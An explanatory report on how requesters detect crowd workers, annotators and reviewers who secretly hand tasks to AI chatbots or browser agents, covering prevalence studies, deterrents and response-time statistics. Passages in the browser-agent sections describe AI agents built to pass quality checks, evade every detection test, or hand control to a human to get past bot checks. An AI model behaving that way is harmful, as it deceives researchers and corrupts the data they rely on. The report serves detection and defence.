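# Detecting Workers Who Secretly Use AI in Annotation and Review

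## Why it matters whether a person or an AI did the work

Companies, researchers and scientific conferences depend on people, most of them working online, to label data, compare the answers of AI systems, fill in surveys and review papers. Some of these people delegate, meaning they pass part or all of a task to an AI without permission from the requester, the party that commissions the work and receives the answers. The requester rarely sees delegation happen and has to infer it from evidence such as how long an answer took, how a comment is worded, or how closely a worker's choices match an AI's.

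One of the simplest of these jobs is to read a question someone asked a chatbot and choose the better of two replies. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes a fuller version that contractors do for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. They read a real user's prompt, summarize what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of generated replies. If a worker pastes the question and replies into a chatbot and submits the chatbot's choice, the requester gets a plausible answer, quite possibly a good one. But it doesn't learn which reply a person preferred after reading both, which is what it paid for.

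A requester that pays for human judgments and unknowingly gets AI ones has probably also overpaid. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a study of training on preferences produced by AI, estimated that one such judgment cost about $0.06 from a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) and $0.67 from a person. Those prices are old, but a requester satisfied with an AI's judgment could still have bought one directly and known what it was buying.

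Firms that supply this labor treat having an AI do the work as grounds for dismissal. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), Cox reported that contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for doing so. Mercor, which hires such contractors, told Cox that its contracts forbid using language models and that it removes anyone it confirms has used one.

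The loss spreads beyond the single answer because developers train on these choices. Each one is a preference label, a record that a worker judged one reply better than another. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, lays out the usual sequence (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). Workers rank replies, and the developer combines their rankings where several people judged the same case. The developer then fits a reward model, a separate model that gives any reply a score, and uses those scores to train the chatbot. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard rule connecting scores to choices:

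P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies. If the scores are equal, each reply is equally likely to win. If A's score is 2 points higher, A wins about 88% of the time. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The formula doesn't depend on who made the choice. If many workers relay the verdicts of a chatbot that tends to pick long replies, the reward model will learn to score long replies higher, and the developer will mistake this for a human preference. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs, but they depend just as much on honest labels. Developers still buy these labels. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes the model's training and testing, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the tasks it gives to workers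 on data platforms.

Besides preference comparison, delegation to AI causes trouble in labeling, surveys and peer review. A labeler assigns each item to a category, for instance by marking whether a comment is toxic. A survey respondent reports attitudes, habits or experiences through fixed options and sometimes free text. A peer reviewer writes an assessment of a paper to help a conference decide whether to accept it. A review may provide several paragraphs to inspect, while a label may be a single click. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out that multiple-choice answers give detectors based on writing style almost nothing to analyze.

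### Polishing, pasting and browser agents

"Using AI" covers at least three behaviors. A worker may do the task and ask an AI to polish the wording or check an answer. A worker may paste in answers that an AI produced. A browser agent, an AI that operates a web browser, may complete the task with nobody at the keyboard. An AI-assisted worker is someone who takes only some answers or wording from an AI. An AI-substituted worker is an account whose answers all come from an AI, whether a person pastes them or an agent enters them.

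When workers polish their writing with AI, the wording becomes AI-like but the judgment is still their own, so proving that an AI touched the text doesn't show that it did the thinking. The organizers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) faced this problem when they wrote their rules for 2026. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) explains that a conference that lets reviewers polish their text with AI can no longer use certain AI-detection tools to show that a reviewer broke the rules.

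Checking an answer with AI has the opposite profile. The page may show no trace of a machine, yet the judgment may have moved. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 annotators labeled subjective material, some of them with an AI's suggested labels in view. The suggestions did not make people faster. They did make people more confident, and the mix of labels shifted toward the one the AI had proposed. A requester watching the clock would have noticed nothing. (The experimenters displayed the suggestions inside the task, though. Someone consulting a chatbot in secret has to carry the question out and the answer back, which takes time and can leave traces.)

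If anything reveals that a worker pasted from an AI tool, it is the copying, changing windows and pasting, and often an early finish. An identity check will find nothing wrong, because a real person is still using the account. According to Cox, the staff who police OpenAI's contractors look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very quick completion. They have internal written instructions to judge the overall pattern and not to use automated detectors, which are described as unreliable. But using AI only to polish an answer would also produce such words and punctuation. Workers may also finish quickly for other reasons, innocent or not. One contractor told Cox of choosing replies at random, or picking the worst on purpose, without using AI.

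A browser agent reads the page and fills it in, so the worker doesn't need to copy text to and from a chatbot. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a set of experiments on AI use by survey respondents, found no sign that participants in July and August 2025 had used one, and noted that usage quotas and subscription fees made agents less practical than asking a chatbot. Those obstacles have weakened. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026), Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues had off-the-shelf agents complete an entire survey by themselves, some at no running cost beyond electricity. The useful evidence for detecting an agent is how the page was operated and whether the account belongs to a real person.

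Even the term "agent" may be too broad. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish an agent that completes a survey after a person gives it the link from one that operates within a survey panel without human help. The second must build and maintain a credible account history, which is much harder than completing one questionnaire. This distinction is sound, but their confidence in the platforms' defenses calls for some caution because one of the five authors works for Prolific, a company that recruits online participants, and another used to advise it.

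A worker's conduct does not always fit one category. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) describe a continuum from help with translation to full automation, with no clear cutoffs. They also note that an agent stopped by a bot check can briefly hand control to its owner and then continue. Zhang and colleagues model a worker who alternates, answering some share of the items honestly and copying an AI or guessing on the rest. For such a worker, it is better to ask how much of the work came from an AI than whether the worker is a cheat.

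### When AI help is harmless and when it defeats the purpose

A worker who uses an AI to find the year a company was founded, and confirms the answer, has done the job, because the requester only needs the right year. But if the requester wants to know whether people trust the company, an AI's answer is useless, however sensible it sounds.

Researchers who collect such data mostly draw the line in this way. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 of them, largely from language-technology research. Of the 120 who gave a view on when workers' AI use is acceptable, about half named situations in which some help would be fine, most often polishing the language of an answer, and less often factual tasks or the checking of AI drafts. A third had in mind studies that are themselves about how people use AI. Only 14 said it was never acceptable.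 Where a study measures attitudes, personality or personal experience, the paper advises restricting AI use. (Nine of the 155 admitted to filling in parts of this very survey with AI; nobody had told them not to.)

Machine-learning conferences make similar distinctions in their rules. ICML banned some of its 2026 reviewers from using AI at all. The others could ask an AI to explain a concept, find related work or polish the finished review, but not to summarize the paper or name its strengths and weaknesses. ICLR requires reviewers to disclose their use of a language model and holds them responsible for its output. Disclosure matters because a requester who knows about the help can exclude the answer or analyze it separately.

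Preference labels are the difficult case, because requesters do not always say what they want from annotators. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide independent evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have a kind of authority, as a representative group of the public, to decide how a system should behave.

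Delegating the work to an AI undermines some of these roles more than others. An AI that applied company policy faithfully might extend the designers' judgments rather well. Its answers are weaker evidence than they look, because if three workers consult the same model, their agreement is one opinion counted three times. The evidence is weaker still if the requester is using people to check that model, because the model is then helping to grade itself. The answers have no authority, because on Coyne's account authority depends on who the annotators are, and a chatbot is not a member of the public it would represent.

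### Why exam security is a natural place to look

Publishers of standardized tests have long had to detect cheating that nobody witnessed. A candidate may copy a neighbor's answers or memorize leaked questions, and the publisher has only the answers and, for a computer-based test, the time spent on each question. Response times can reveal that someone solved a long problem faster than anyone could read it. A person-fit statistic measures how improbable one candidate's pattern of answers is under a model fitted to everyone, so it can flag someone who misses easy questions and gets hard ones right. An answer-similarity index measures whether two sets of answers match more often than independent work would explain.

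Shared mistakes provide most of the evidence in that last comparison, because two candidates who share correct answers may both know the material. Suppose two candidates miss the same ten questions, each with three equally tempting wrong options. If they worked independently, they would pick the same wrong option on about three of the questions. The chance of matching on all ten would be 1 in 3^10, or about 1 in 59,000.

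An annotation task often has no correct answer, and then the requester can't look for shared mistakes as a sign of copying. If two workers prefer the same reply, they may have copied from the same AI, or the reply may just be better. Unlike an exam publisher, the requester can run its own tasks through one or more AI models and keep the results as reference answers. These only approximate what the worker may have copied, because the requester does not know which model the worker used or how the worker phrased the question.

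A second difference is that exam candidates usually answer many of the same questions, whereas requesters divide a dataset among workers. If each worker labels 100 items drawn at random from 10,000, two workers will share one item on average, far too few for an answer-similarity index. Reference answers help here too, because each worker's labels can be compared with them on all 100 items.

A student who copies from a neighbor in an exam also copies the neighbor's errors. An AI may well answer better than the worker would have, so work delegated to it can pass accuracy checks and look like unusual diligence. Any number of workers can also copy from the same AI, and Zhang and colleagues note that answers taken from AI models can agree with one another even more strongly than the answers of people who made an effort. In a majority vote among three workers, two who pasted from the same model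 will outvote the one who did the reading, and a quality check based on agreement will then mark the honest worker as unreliable.

### Four ways to count errors

Any of these methods will miss some workers who delegate to AI and flag some honest ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 workers delegate. The base rate, or the share of workers who actually delegate, is then 10%. If a method flags 80 of those 100, its sensitivity is 80%, and it misses the other 20. If it also flags 9 of the 900 honest workers, its false positive rate is 1%.

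Even a method that wrongly flags each honest worker only 1% of the time is likely to flag at least one in a large batch. The probability of at least one false flag among all the cases tested together is called the family-wise error rate. With 900 honest workers, each running an independent 1% risk, it is 1 − 0.99^900, which is above 99.9%. To keep it to 1% for the whole batch, each honest worker's risk of being flagged could be no more than about 1 in 90,000.

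Standards this strict can be met, but a method that meets them may miss many violations. ICML removed 795 reviews by people who had agreed to use no AI and rejected 497 papers connected with those reviewers, a penalty severe enough that false accusations had to be rare. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, put the probability of having wrongly flagged even one review at 0.0001. They also concede that their method was easy to evade and may have caught only the most careless users. Its overall sensitivity to AI use is therefore unknown, and 795 is better read as a minimum than as a full count of violations.

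## Estimating how many workers use AI, and what reduces it

The chance that a flagged worker used AI depends on the base rate. Suppose 10 of 1,000 workers delegate, instead of the 100 in the earlier example. A method with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag 8 of them and about 10 honest workers. More than half of its flags would be false, compared with about one in ten before. Published estimates of AI use among online workers range from 1% to more than 80%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted, the platform and the kind of task.

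### Paid summaries in 2023

One widely cited estimate is based on 46 short summaries. Around June 1, 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs, $1 each to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words. To detect AI-written summaries, they built a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories. They trained it on summaries people had written for the same task before ChatGPT existed and summaries ChatGPT produced from the task's instructions. The classifier was right on 99% of the examples it had not seen in training.

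The classifier gives each summary a probability of being AI-written. That probability was above 50% for 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) and above 98% for 15 of them (33%). The paper's headline range of 33–46% comes from these two thresholds and is not a margin of error. The 95% confidence intervals, which show how far chance could have moved each figure in so small a sample, together span 20% to 61%. Keystroke records gave the classifier some support, because workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything and it labeled all five human.

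The authors chose summarizing because it is laborious for a person and easy for a chatbot, and they left open whether the figure would hold for other tasks. A month later a larger team repeated the job on Prolific with 168 workers. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, estimated that about a third of these summaries came from an AI. (One of the six authors works for Prolific, so one of the higher rates on record for the platform comes partly from its own staff.)

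They calculated the share in three ways. Counting the summaries above 50% gave 33.3%, averaging the adjusted probabilities gave 35.2%, and correcting the count for the classifier's error rates gave 35.4%. The usual correction is:

base rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Suppose a classifier flags 33% of summaries and has a false positive rate of 2% and a sensitivity of 90%. The estimated share of summaries written with AI is then (33 − 2)/(90 − 2), or about 35%. This is close to the flagged share because the false alarms and misses nearly cancel. When AI use is rare, false alarms outnumber misses and can make up most of the flags.

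Records of whether workers copied text allow a rough check on the Prolific figure. The classifier labeled 55% of summaries as AI-written when workers had copied text and 9% when they had not. Even if all of that 9% were false alarms, the formula would lower the estimate only to about 27%, assuming the same false-alarm rate for all workers and no missed AI-written summaries.

### Asking workers not to use AI, and making it harder

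Later in July 2023 the same team tested ways to discourage AI use on 720 Prolific workers, whom they split at random into nine groups of about 80. Some workers received no request about AI, some received an indirect one to summarize in their own words, and some received a direct request not to use a language model. The team combined each of these with one of three page designs: an ordinary page, a page that showed the abstract as an image, and a page that blocked copying and pasting. The classifier's estimates of AI use were:

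| | Ordinary page | Abstract as an image | No copying or pasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Averaging along the rows and columns gives the effect of each measure. The indirect request lowered AI use by about 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The direct request lowered it by about 6 points, blocking copy and paste by 7, and the image by 8. Combining the direct request with either the copy-and-paste block or the image lowered the rate from 27.6% to about 16%, or roughly one worker in six, a reduction described in the paper as almost half.

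The direct request may have made some workers less candid without changing what they did. On the ordinary page, the share who admitted using ChatGPT fell from 15.8% to 3.0%, while the classifier's estimate barely changed. But among workers who could not paste, admissions rose from 4.9% to 9.1%, and the groups were so small that the pattern could be noise. Better evidence that admissions are unreliable in general comes from the 31 workers across the experiment who left strong traces of AI use, such as an impossibly quick finish or pasted text from ChatGPT's interface, since only 11 of them admitted it.

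The 2025 version of *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, published in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, adds that the hurdles likely helped by reducing the time workers could save with AI. Workers who admitted using AI finished in about 22% less time than the others, but among workers who faced a hurdle, the time saving was no longer statistically significant.

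These measures have drawbacks. AI-written summaries kept more of an abstract's essential terms than human ones did (40% against 31%), and workers who received the direct request kept about 6% fewer than those who did not. The suspected reason is that these workers became wary of copying phrases from the original. Blocking paste also removes a source of evidence, because the requester can no longer see who would have pasted.

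The image hurdle is weaker now because ChatGPT became able to read images before the article was finished, so a worker can send it a screenshot. Prolific still recommends both hurdles on its help pages and says that combining them nearly halved AI use. But no group in the experiment faced both hurdles, and the reduction came from combining one hurdle with the direct request.

### Matching ChatGPT histories to Prolific records

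*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) uses workers' ChatGPT conversations to identify AI use, rather than inferring it from the text they submit, as a classifier does. In the winter of 2026, 767 Prolific workers had donated their ChatGPT histories to an unrelated study. That summer the researchers invited them to upload their Prolific records as well, without telling them they were invited because of the earlier donation, and 425 did.

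The two sets of records overlapped for 408 of these workers. They had made 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026, each with a start and end time. Workers had sent ChatGPT at least one message during 12,564 of those submissions. The researchers used a language model to classify whether ChatGPT had supplied an answer to the study or added materially to one in these conversations. The model classified 7,100 submissions, or 1.00% of the total, as involving such help. The lead author labeled 100 of the overlapping tasks by hand, and these labels matched the model's on 88.

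Errors in that labeling cannot raise the figure by much. Even if every message workers sent during a task had been a request for an answer, the rate would be only 1.76%. The 1% also includes help that a requester allowed or asked for, so the share of submissions involving delegation in the strict sense may be lower.

Most of these workers (68.4%) had used ChatGPT on at least one study, but only 13.5% had used it on at least 2% of their submissions. The 21 heaviest users, 5% of the sample, made 64% of the assisted submissions, and without them the overall rate would drop to 0.40%. The published figures imply that even these 21 used ChatGPT on only about 5% or 6% of their submissions. Because they did most tasks without visible help from ChatGPT, they are harder to recognize than a worker who pastes every answer from it.

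Workers who used ChatGPT usually used it for only part of a study. In 40% of the assisted submissions, the worker had a single exchange with it. In the others, the time between the first and last messages was typically less than a third of the worker's total time.

About 53% of AI-assisted submissions involved bounded answers, such as a choice, a rating or a number, and 55% involved personal or subjective answers, such as an attitude or an evaluation. The categories overlap. Prolific offers researchers a detector of AI assistance, but it only examines answers to open-ended questions, so it doesn't cover about half of this activity.

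Workers who used AI almost never lost pay for it. Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions for payment, against 99.7% of the others. They also paid in all 60 cases where the study's ban on AI was visible in the conversation. Approval does not prove that the data went unexamined, because a researcher can pay a worker and still drop the answers from the analysis.

### What workers admit when someone asks

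In July 2026 the same team also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers. They asked 504 of them directly whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a Prolific study, and 11.3% said yes. The other 1,996 took part in a list experiment, a technique for asking about embarrassing conduct without learning any individual's answer. Participants see a list of statements and report how many are true of them, but not which ones. Some see only harmless statements, for instance that they recently joined a study at a scheduled time. Others see the same list plus the statement about AI. If the first group averages, say, 1.50 and the second 1.64, the difference of 0.14 implies that about 14% of people consider the added statement true of themselves.

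Sehgal and colleagues used two lists, arranged so that every respondent saw the AI statement exactly once, and averaged the results. The estimate was 14.2%, with a 95% interval from 9.7% to 18.7%. That is statistically indistinguishable from the 11.3% who admitted it openly, so the extra privacy bought little if any candor. (In an earlier survey, which Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, describes, a third of online respondents said they had used such tools to answer questions.)

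Both figures are far below the 68% in the chat histories. Part of the gap arises because the histories come from people who use ChatGPT at least weekly, while only about 63% of the surveyed workers do. But if 68% of those weekly users had used it on a study, that would be at least 43% of all surveyed workers, three times the list experiment's estimate. Some respondents may have forgotten a single lapse from years ago. The 68% is also more sensitive to labeling errors than the 1%, since one mislabeled conversation is enough to count someone as having "ever" used AI, and the 408 workers averaged more than 1,700 submissions each. Still, the gap is too wide for requesters to rely on workers' own accounts, even anonymous ones, to measure AI use.

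The chat histories also have gaps. They cover only one platform and one chatbot, and 76.5% of the donors used another AI service more than once a month. A worker who pasted studies into Claude or Gemini, or ran a browser agent outside ChatGPT, would appear honest in this data. Studying only weekly ChatGPT users biases the estimate in the other direction, since they probably use AI on tasks more than the average worker does. The researchers do not claim to know which bias is larger.

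The sample may also be biased, because workers who had relied on ChatGPT for paid studies had an obvious reason not to donate their histories. Of 2,884 people who met the criteria for the original study, 767 completed it and donated. People who refused the later request for Prolific records used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed, but the researchers had no such comparison for people who never donated. The measured rate did not rise over more than three years, though the records stop in February 2026.

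### How many accounts are browser agents

Much of the fear that agents are filling in surveys on their own comes from *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025). Westwood built an agent that passed 99.8% of quality checks over 6,000 trials, but did not measure how many agents were actually filling in surveys.

Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common AI agents are among online survey respondents in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. They recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from 10 platforms and ran an automated check of the environment in which each person or program completed the survey. The check flagged 11–16% of respondents on MTurk and 1% or fewer on every other platform.

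Before relying on the check, the team tested it on 125 surveys completed by AI agents and 124 completed by people, and it made no mistakes. Gordon told Retraction Watch (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, 2026) that the agents included ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and one built by Prolific. The responses flagged in the real samples showed low comprehension and consistency, whereas actual AI agents outscored people on nearly every measure. Gordon concludes that most of the flagged cases were old-fashioned scripted bots.

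That conclusion is plausible, but a check that caught crude bots and missed good agents would produce the same data. The only evidence against that possibility is the test on five known agents, which outsiders cannot repeat. Prolific created the tool, funded the study and employs two of its authors. Westwood, who declined an invitation to collaborate, told Retraction Watch that nobody can verify the findings because the company has not given outside researchers access to the tool. Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, also cites the result in an open letter as a reason to consider the threat more hypothetical than real for now.

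In a later independent study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave a set of tests for detecting AI to 211 people in person, to learn how often real humans fail, and then to respondents on seven platforms. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five most effective tests. The rate was 6.0% on Prolific, 19.6% on a panel from the survey company Qualtrics, and 41.0% on MTurk, where the team recruited through the firm CloudResearch.

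If the tests caught every agent, the correction formula would turn Prolific's 6.0% into about 3.7%. With 200 respondents, the study could not statistically distinguish Prolific's rate from the in-person rate. Not every failure is an agent, since a person who pastes from a chatbot can also fail the typing test. This probably explains part of the difference between these rates and Gordon's. Both studies found that MTurk is much worse than the rest, but they differ on whether the rest are clean. A fifth of respondents failed on a Qualtrics panel, which is hard to call clean.

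Tests like these could still miss a very good agent. The team asked an expert who knew all the tests to build an agent that would pass them, and it escaped detection every time. However, it cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1, and it took 22.5 minutes, while people took about 8. Using such an agent loses money for now, but that could change if prices fall, and some off-the-shelf agents already cost little more than the electricity to run them.

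### Westwood and Frederick against Rothschild and colleagues

Much of the public argument took place in short letters to *PNAS*. Early in 2026, Van der Stigchel and colleagues extended Westwood's warning from surveys to behavioral experiments. Based on patterns in response times, they suggested that bots might already have entered one of their datasets from Prolific. Westwood and Samuel Frederick replied with a letter, calling the contamination "real and substantial" in its title. According to Zhang and colleagues, Westwood and Frederick had audited one platform using typing speed and pasting. Sehgal and colleagues report that the two projected in their letter that AI assistance in 4.4% of responses would distort a survey result by 2.3 percentage points.

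Rothschild and colleagues argued that the letter and Westwood's earlier paper confuse people who get help from a chatbot with agents that work alone, so evidence of pasting doesn't show how common agents are. They also said that Westwood and Frederick did not indicate that they had applied the usual safeguards before counting, and that without these their rate would be higher than a typical researcher would see. They noted that the letter did not include its survey questions, sampling procedure, or analysis, and that Westwood had withheld the agent's code. *PNAS* rejected their reply in May 2026, and they posted it online unchanged.

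The complaint about missing materials is hard to answer. A rate of a few percent means little unless readers know how often the same test flags honest people, and 2.4% of the people Zhang and colleagues tested in person failed one of their tests. But the complaint applies equally to Gordon's study, because outsiders cannot examine its detector either. Gordon and Rothschild co-wrote both papers.

The point about safeguards is weaker. Rothschild and colleagues cite the prevention experiment on Prolific as proof that effective methods exist, but about 16% of workers in it still used AI under the best combination of measures. Sehgal and colleagues observed that researchers rejected only 0.4% of AI-assisted work, so ordinary quality control did not remove most of it.

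The response-time patterns behind the original suspicion of bots on Prolific could not establish that bots were present. Another researcher demonstrated this, and Van der Stigchel's group accepts it in a follow-up, *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*. The group still maintains that such studies are vulnerable.

The two sides sound closer in interviews than in print. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* (2026), Westwood concedes that the most common form of fraud is probably still people rushing through surveys for money. Leib Litman, a cofounder of CloudResearch, compares an agent that completes its maker's own survey to a thief who robs a piggy bank rather than a bank vault, but he thinks agents could soon become a serious problem. They still disagree about detection. Litman, whose company sells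 access to survey participants, says detection is close to 100% accurate, while Westwood thinks detecting AI is practically impossible outside narrow situations.

### Why 1% and 30% can both be right

Differences between platforms are the easiest to see, because several studies each used one method on both Prolific and MTurk. *A Penny for Your Prompts*, for example, included about 50 people from each.

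| What the researchers counted | Prolific | MTurk | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written summaries, 2023 | 33–35% | 33–46% | Veselovsky and colleagues |
| Suspicious pasting or an admission, 2025 | 8% | 84% | *A Penny for Your Prompts* |
| Browser agents and bots, 2026 | 1% or less | 11–16% | Gordon and colleagues |
| Failure on any of five AI tests, 2026 | 6% | 41% | Zhang and colleagues |

In 2023, MTurk and Prolific appeared to have similar rates of AI use, at least for summaries. In the later studies, MTurk's rate is more than six times Prolific's, whichever measure the researchers used. MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, so its figures matter mostly for judging data already collected.

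The 1% and 33% estimates both come from Prolific, so the platform cannot explain the difference between them. The kind of task matters more here. The researchers chose the summarizing task because AI does it easily, whereas the chat histories covered whatever the workers happened to do over three years. Much of that was probably quick clicking that would take longer to paste into a chatbot than to answer. Suppose 3% of tasks resemble summarizing and workers use AI on 30% of those, but on only 0.1% of everything else. The overall rate is then 1.0%. These numbers are invented, but they show how little the two findings conflict. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (Lin, 2026), a review of this literature, also places tasks with a lot of text at the highest risk.

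Intermediate figures fit the same explanation. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026) compared keystrokes with finished answers for 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025 and concluded that about 9% had used an AI or some other outside source, despite measures to deter it. Rilla and colleagues report evidently AI-written responses in up to 45% of submissions to their own lab's studies. That figure is a maximum, and *A Penny for Your Prompts* treats it as a count of people who copied or pasted, which people also do for reasons other than using AI.

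Estimates also depend on whether they count workers or submissions. The two shares are equal in a study where each worker makes one submission, but they can differ widely when workers complete many tasks. A worker who uses AI on a random 1% of tasks has a 63% chance of having used it at least once after 100 tasks, and is almost certain to have done so after 500. Most workers could therefore have used AI on paid tasks even if 99% of submissions were made without it.

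A requester needs an estimate for its own kind of task. The rate is likely to be far above 1% for written summaries, but 1% may be too high an estimate for single-click questions on a well-run platform.

### Contractors who train AI models

Participants in these studies often earn only a dollar or two per task. The contractors who rate and correct the output of commercial chatbots work under different conditions, and nobody appears to have published a rate of AI use for them.

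The available evidence is testimony. Two of the three contractors on OpenAI projects who spoke to Cox reported that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One of the three said it happens "all the time" and guessed that, in a group of thousands, "tons" had been caught. Another admitted to using AI and provided what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. According to one contractor, people also post examples in internal chat channels to ask whether an AI wrote them, and the answer is usually yes. This is weak evidence of how common AI use is, because people post examples that already look suspicious.

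None of this can be turned into a percentage. Some of the projects involve more than ten thousand contractors, so "tons" could mean 1% or 10%. Mercor told Cox that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, but didn't say how many contractors it has removed. Even a count of dismissals would not give an accurate rate. Reviewers at the firms OpenAI contracts with judge by wording, punctuation and speed, so their totals would leave out workers who hide their AI use carefully and might include workers who didn't use AI.

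The Prolific findings suggest that the rate of AI use among contractors who critique chatbot replies is above 1%. Sehgal and colleagues found AI help more often on longer and better-paid tasks, and these contractors must write a lot. But a contractor caught using AI can lose a job, whereas Prolific workers had almost nothing to lose. No published data show which effect is stronger.

A company could run a list experiment on its own contractors, but it would need many of them to learn much. With nearly 2,000 respondents, Sehgal and colleagues obtained a confidence interval 9 percentage points wide. With 200 respondents, the same design would give an interval about 28 points wide. The chat histories also suggest that workers would understate their AI use even if they were anonymous.

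## Checking response times

Workers understate their AI use when asked, so requesters look for signs of it in the work, and speed is one of the signs they rely on most. Of the 44 researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues that they had noticed AI-written answers in their data, 28 named unusually fast completion as a clue. The staff who police OpenAI's contractors look for it too. Response times are easy to collect because annotation software can record when a worker opens and submits each item, even when the answer is a single click. But exam publishers developed their timing methods to catch people who had stopped reading or who already knew the answers, and a worker who consults a chatbot may fit neither description.

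### Rapid guessing and response-time effort

A candidate who answers a long exam question in two seconds can't have read it. Testing researchers call this rapid guessing. They contrast it with solution behavior, in which the candidate spends at least long enough to read the question and attempt it. To tell the two apart, they set a minimum time for each question. In 2005 Steven Wise and Xiaojing Kong used such minimums to define a score for each candidate:

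response-time effort = questions answered in at least the minimum time / all questions answered

A candidate who meets the minimum response time on 45 of 50 questions has a response-time effort of 0.90. The score does not depend on whether the answers are right. Candidates in important exams often guess rapidly near the end, when time is running out, while rapid guesses in low-stakes tests tend to be scattered throughout. According to *Rapid-guessing behavior* (Wise, 2017), rapid guesses in both settings indicate that the person has disengaged from the test.

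This also works well for annotation. If a worker repeatedly picks the better of two 200-word replies in three seconds, the requester can discard those labels without knowing why the worker hurried. Velutharambath and colleagues also consider very fast answers to be low-effort work worth excluding, whether or not the worker used AI.

A three-second click is weak evidence of delegation, though, because copying an item into a chatbot by hand and bringing back the answer takes longer. Someone who clicks after three seconds more likely chose at random, as one of OpenAI's contractors admitted doing. The main exception is a script or browser extension that sends each item to an AI automatically.

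### Separating a fast worker from a fast answer

A fixed minimum time catches only extreme cases. Twelve seconds may be enough for one item and far too little for another, and some people work faster than others. *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling* (van der Linden, 2009) gives an example in which one candidate adds two three-digit numbers in 9 seconds, and another adds the same two numbers plus two more in 13 seconds. The second candidate took longer but may have worked faster, because there was more to add.

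Speed, then, is the amount of work divided by the time it takes, which means that time equals work divided by speed. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. With a term for random variation, the result is the lognormal model of response times:

ln T = β − τ + ε

T is the time, in seconds, that one person spends on one item. β is the item's time demand, which is higher for items that require more reading and thinking. τ is the person's speed, usually scaled so that the average is zero. ε is random variation, normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. σ can differ between items, and the testing literature often gives its reciprocal, α = 1/σ. A high α means that people's times on that item stay close to the prediction.

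Logarithms also suit the shape of the data. Response times can't fall below zero but can be very long, so raw times have a long tail on the slow side. *A lognormal model for response times on test items* (van der Linden, 2006) fitted the model to response times from an entrance test for the US armed forces and found that it matched the data very well. A normal distribution of raw times couldn't reproduce the long tail.

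To judge one answer, a requester computes a standardized residual, the gap between the actual and predicted log times in units of σ:

z = (ln t − (β − τ)) / σ

If an item has a time demand of 4.0 and a worker has a speed of 0.2, the predicted log time is 3.8, which corresponds to about 45 seconds. Suppose the worker answers in 12 seconds, a log time of about 2.48. With a σ of 0.5, z is about −2.6. Only about 1 honest answer in 230 would be that fast, so the requester might well flag it.

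Now suppose a much faster worker, with a speed of 1.2, also answers in 12 seconds. The model predicts about 16 seconds for this worker, so z is only −0.6 and the answer doesn't look suspicious. The same response time is implausibly fast for the first worker, given their normal pace.

A single flag is still weak evidence. If honest workers each give 100 answers, about a third of them will have at least one answer with a z of −2.6 or lower. The number of such answers per worker is more informative, but only if they are a minority of the worker's answers, because a worker who hurries through everything gets a high estimated speed, which makes the individual answers look normal.

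Estimating how long an item should take is harder in annotation than in an exam, because only two or three workers may label the same comment, while thousands of candidates may answer the same exam question. *R-package LNIRT for joint modeling of response accuracy and times* describes a program that can include measured features of the items, such as word counts, and can handle data in which each person answers only some of the items. A requester can therefore use data on similar items to predict how long a new one should take.

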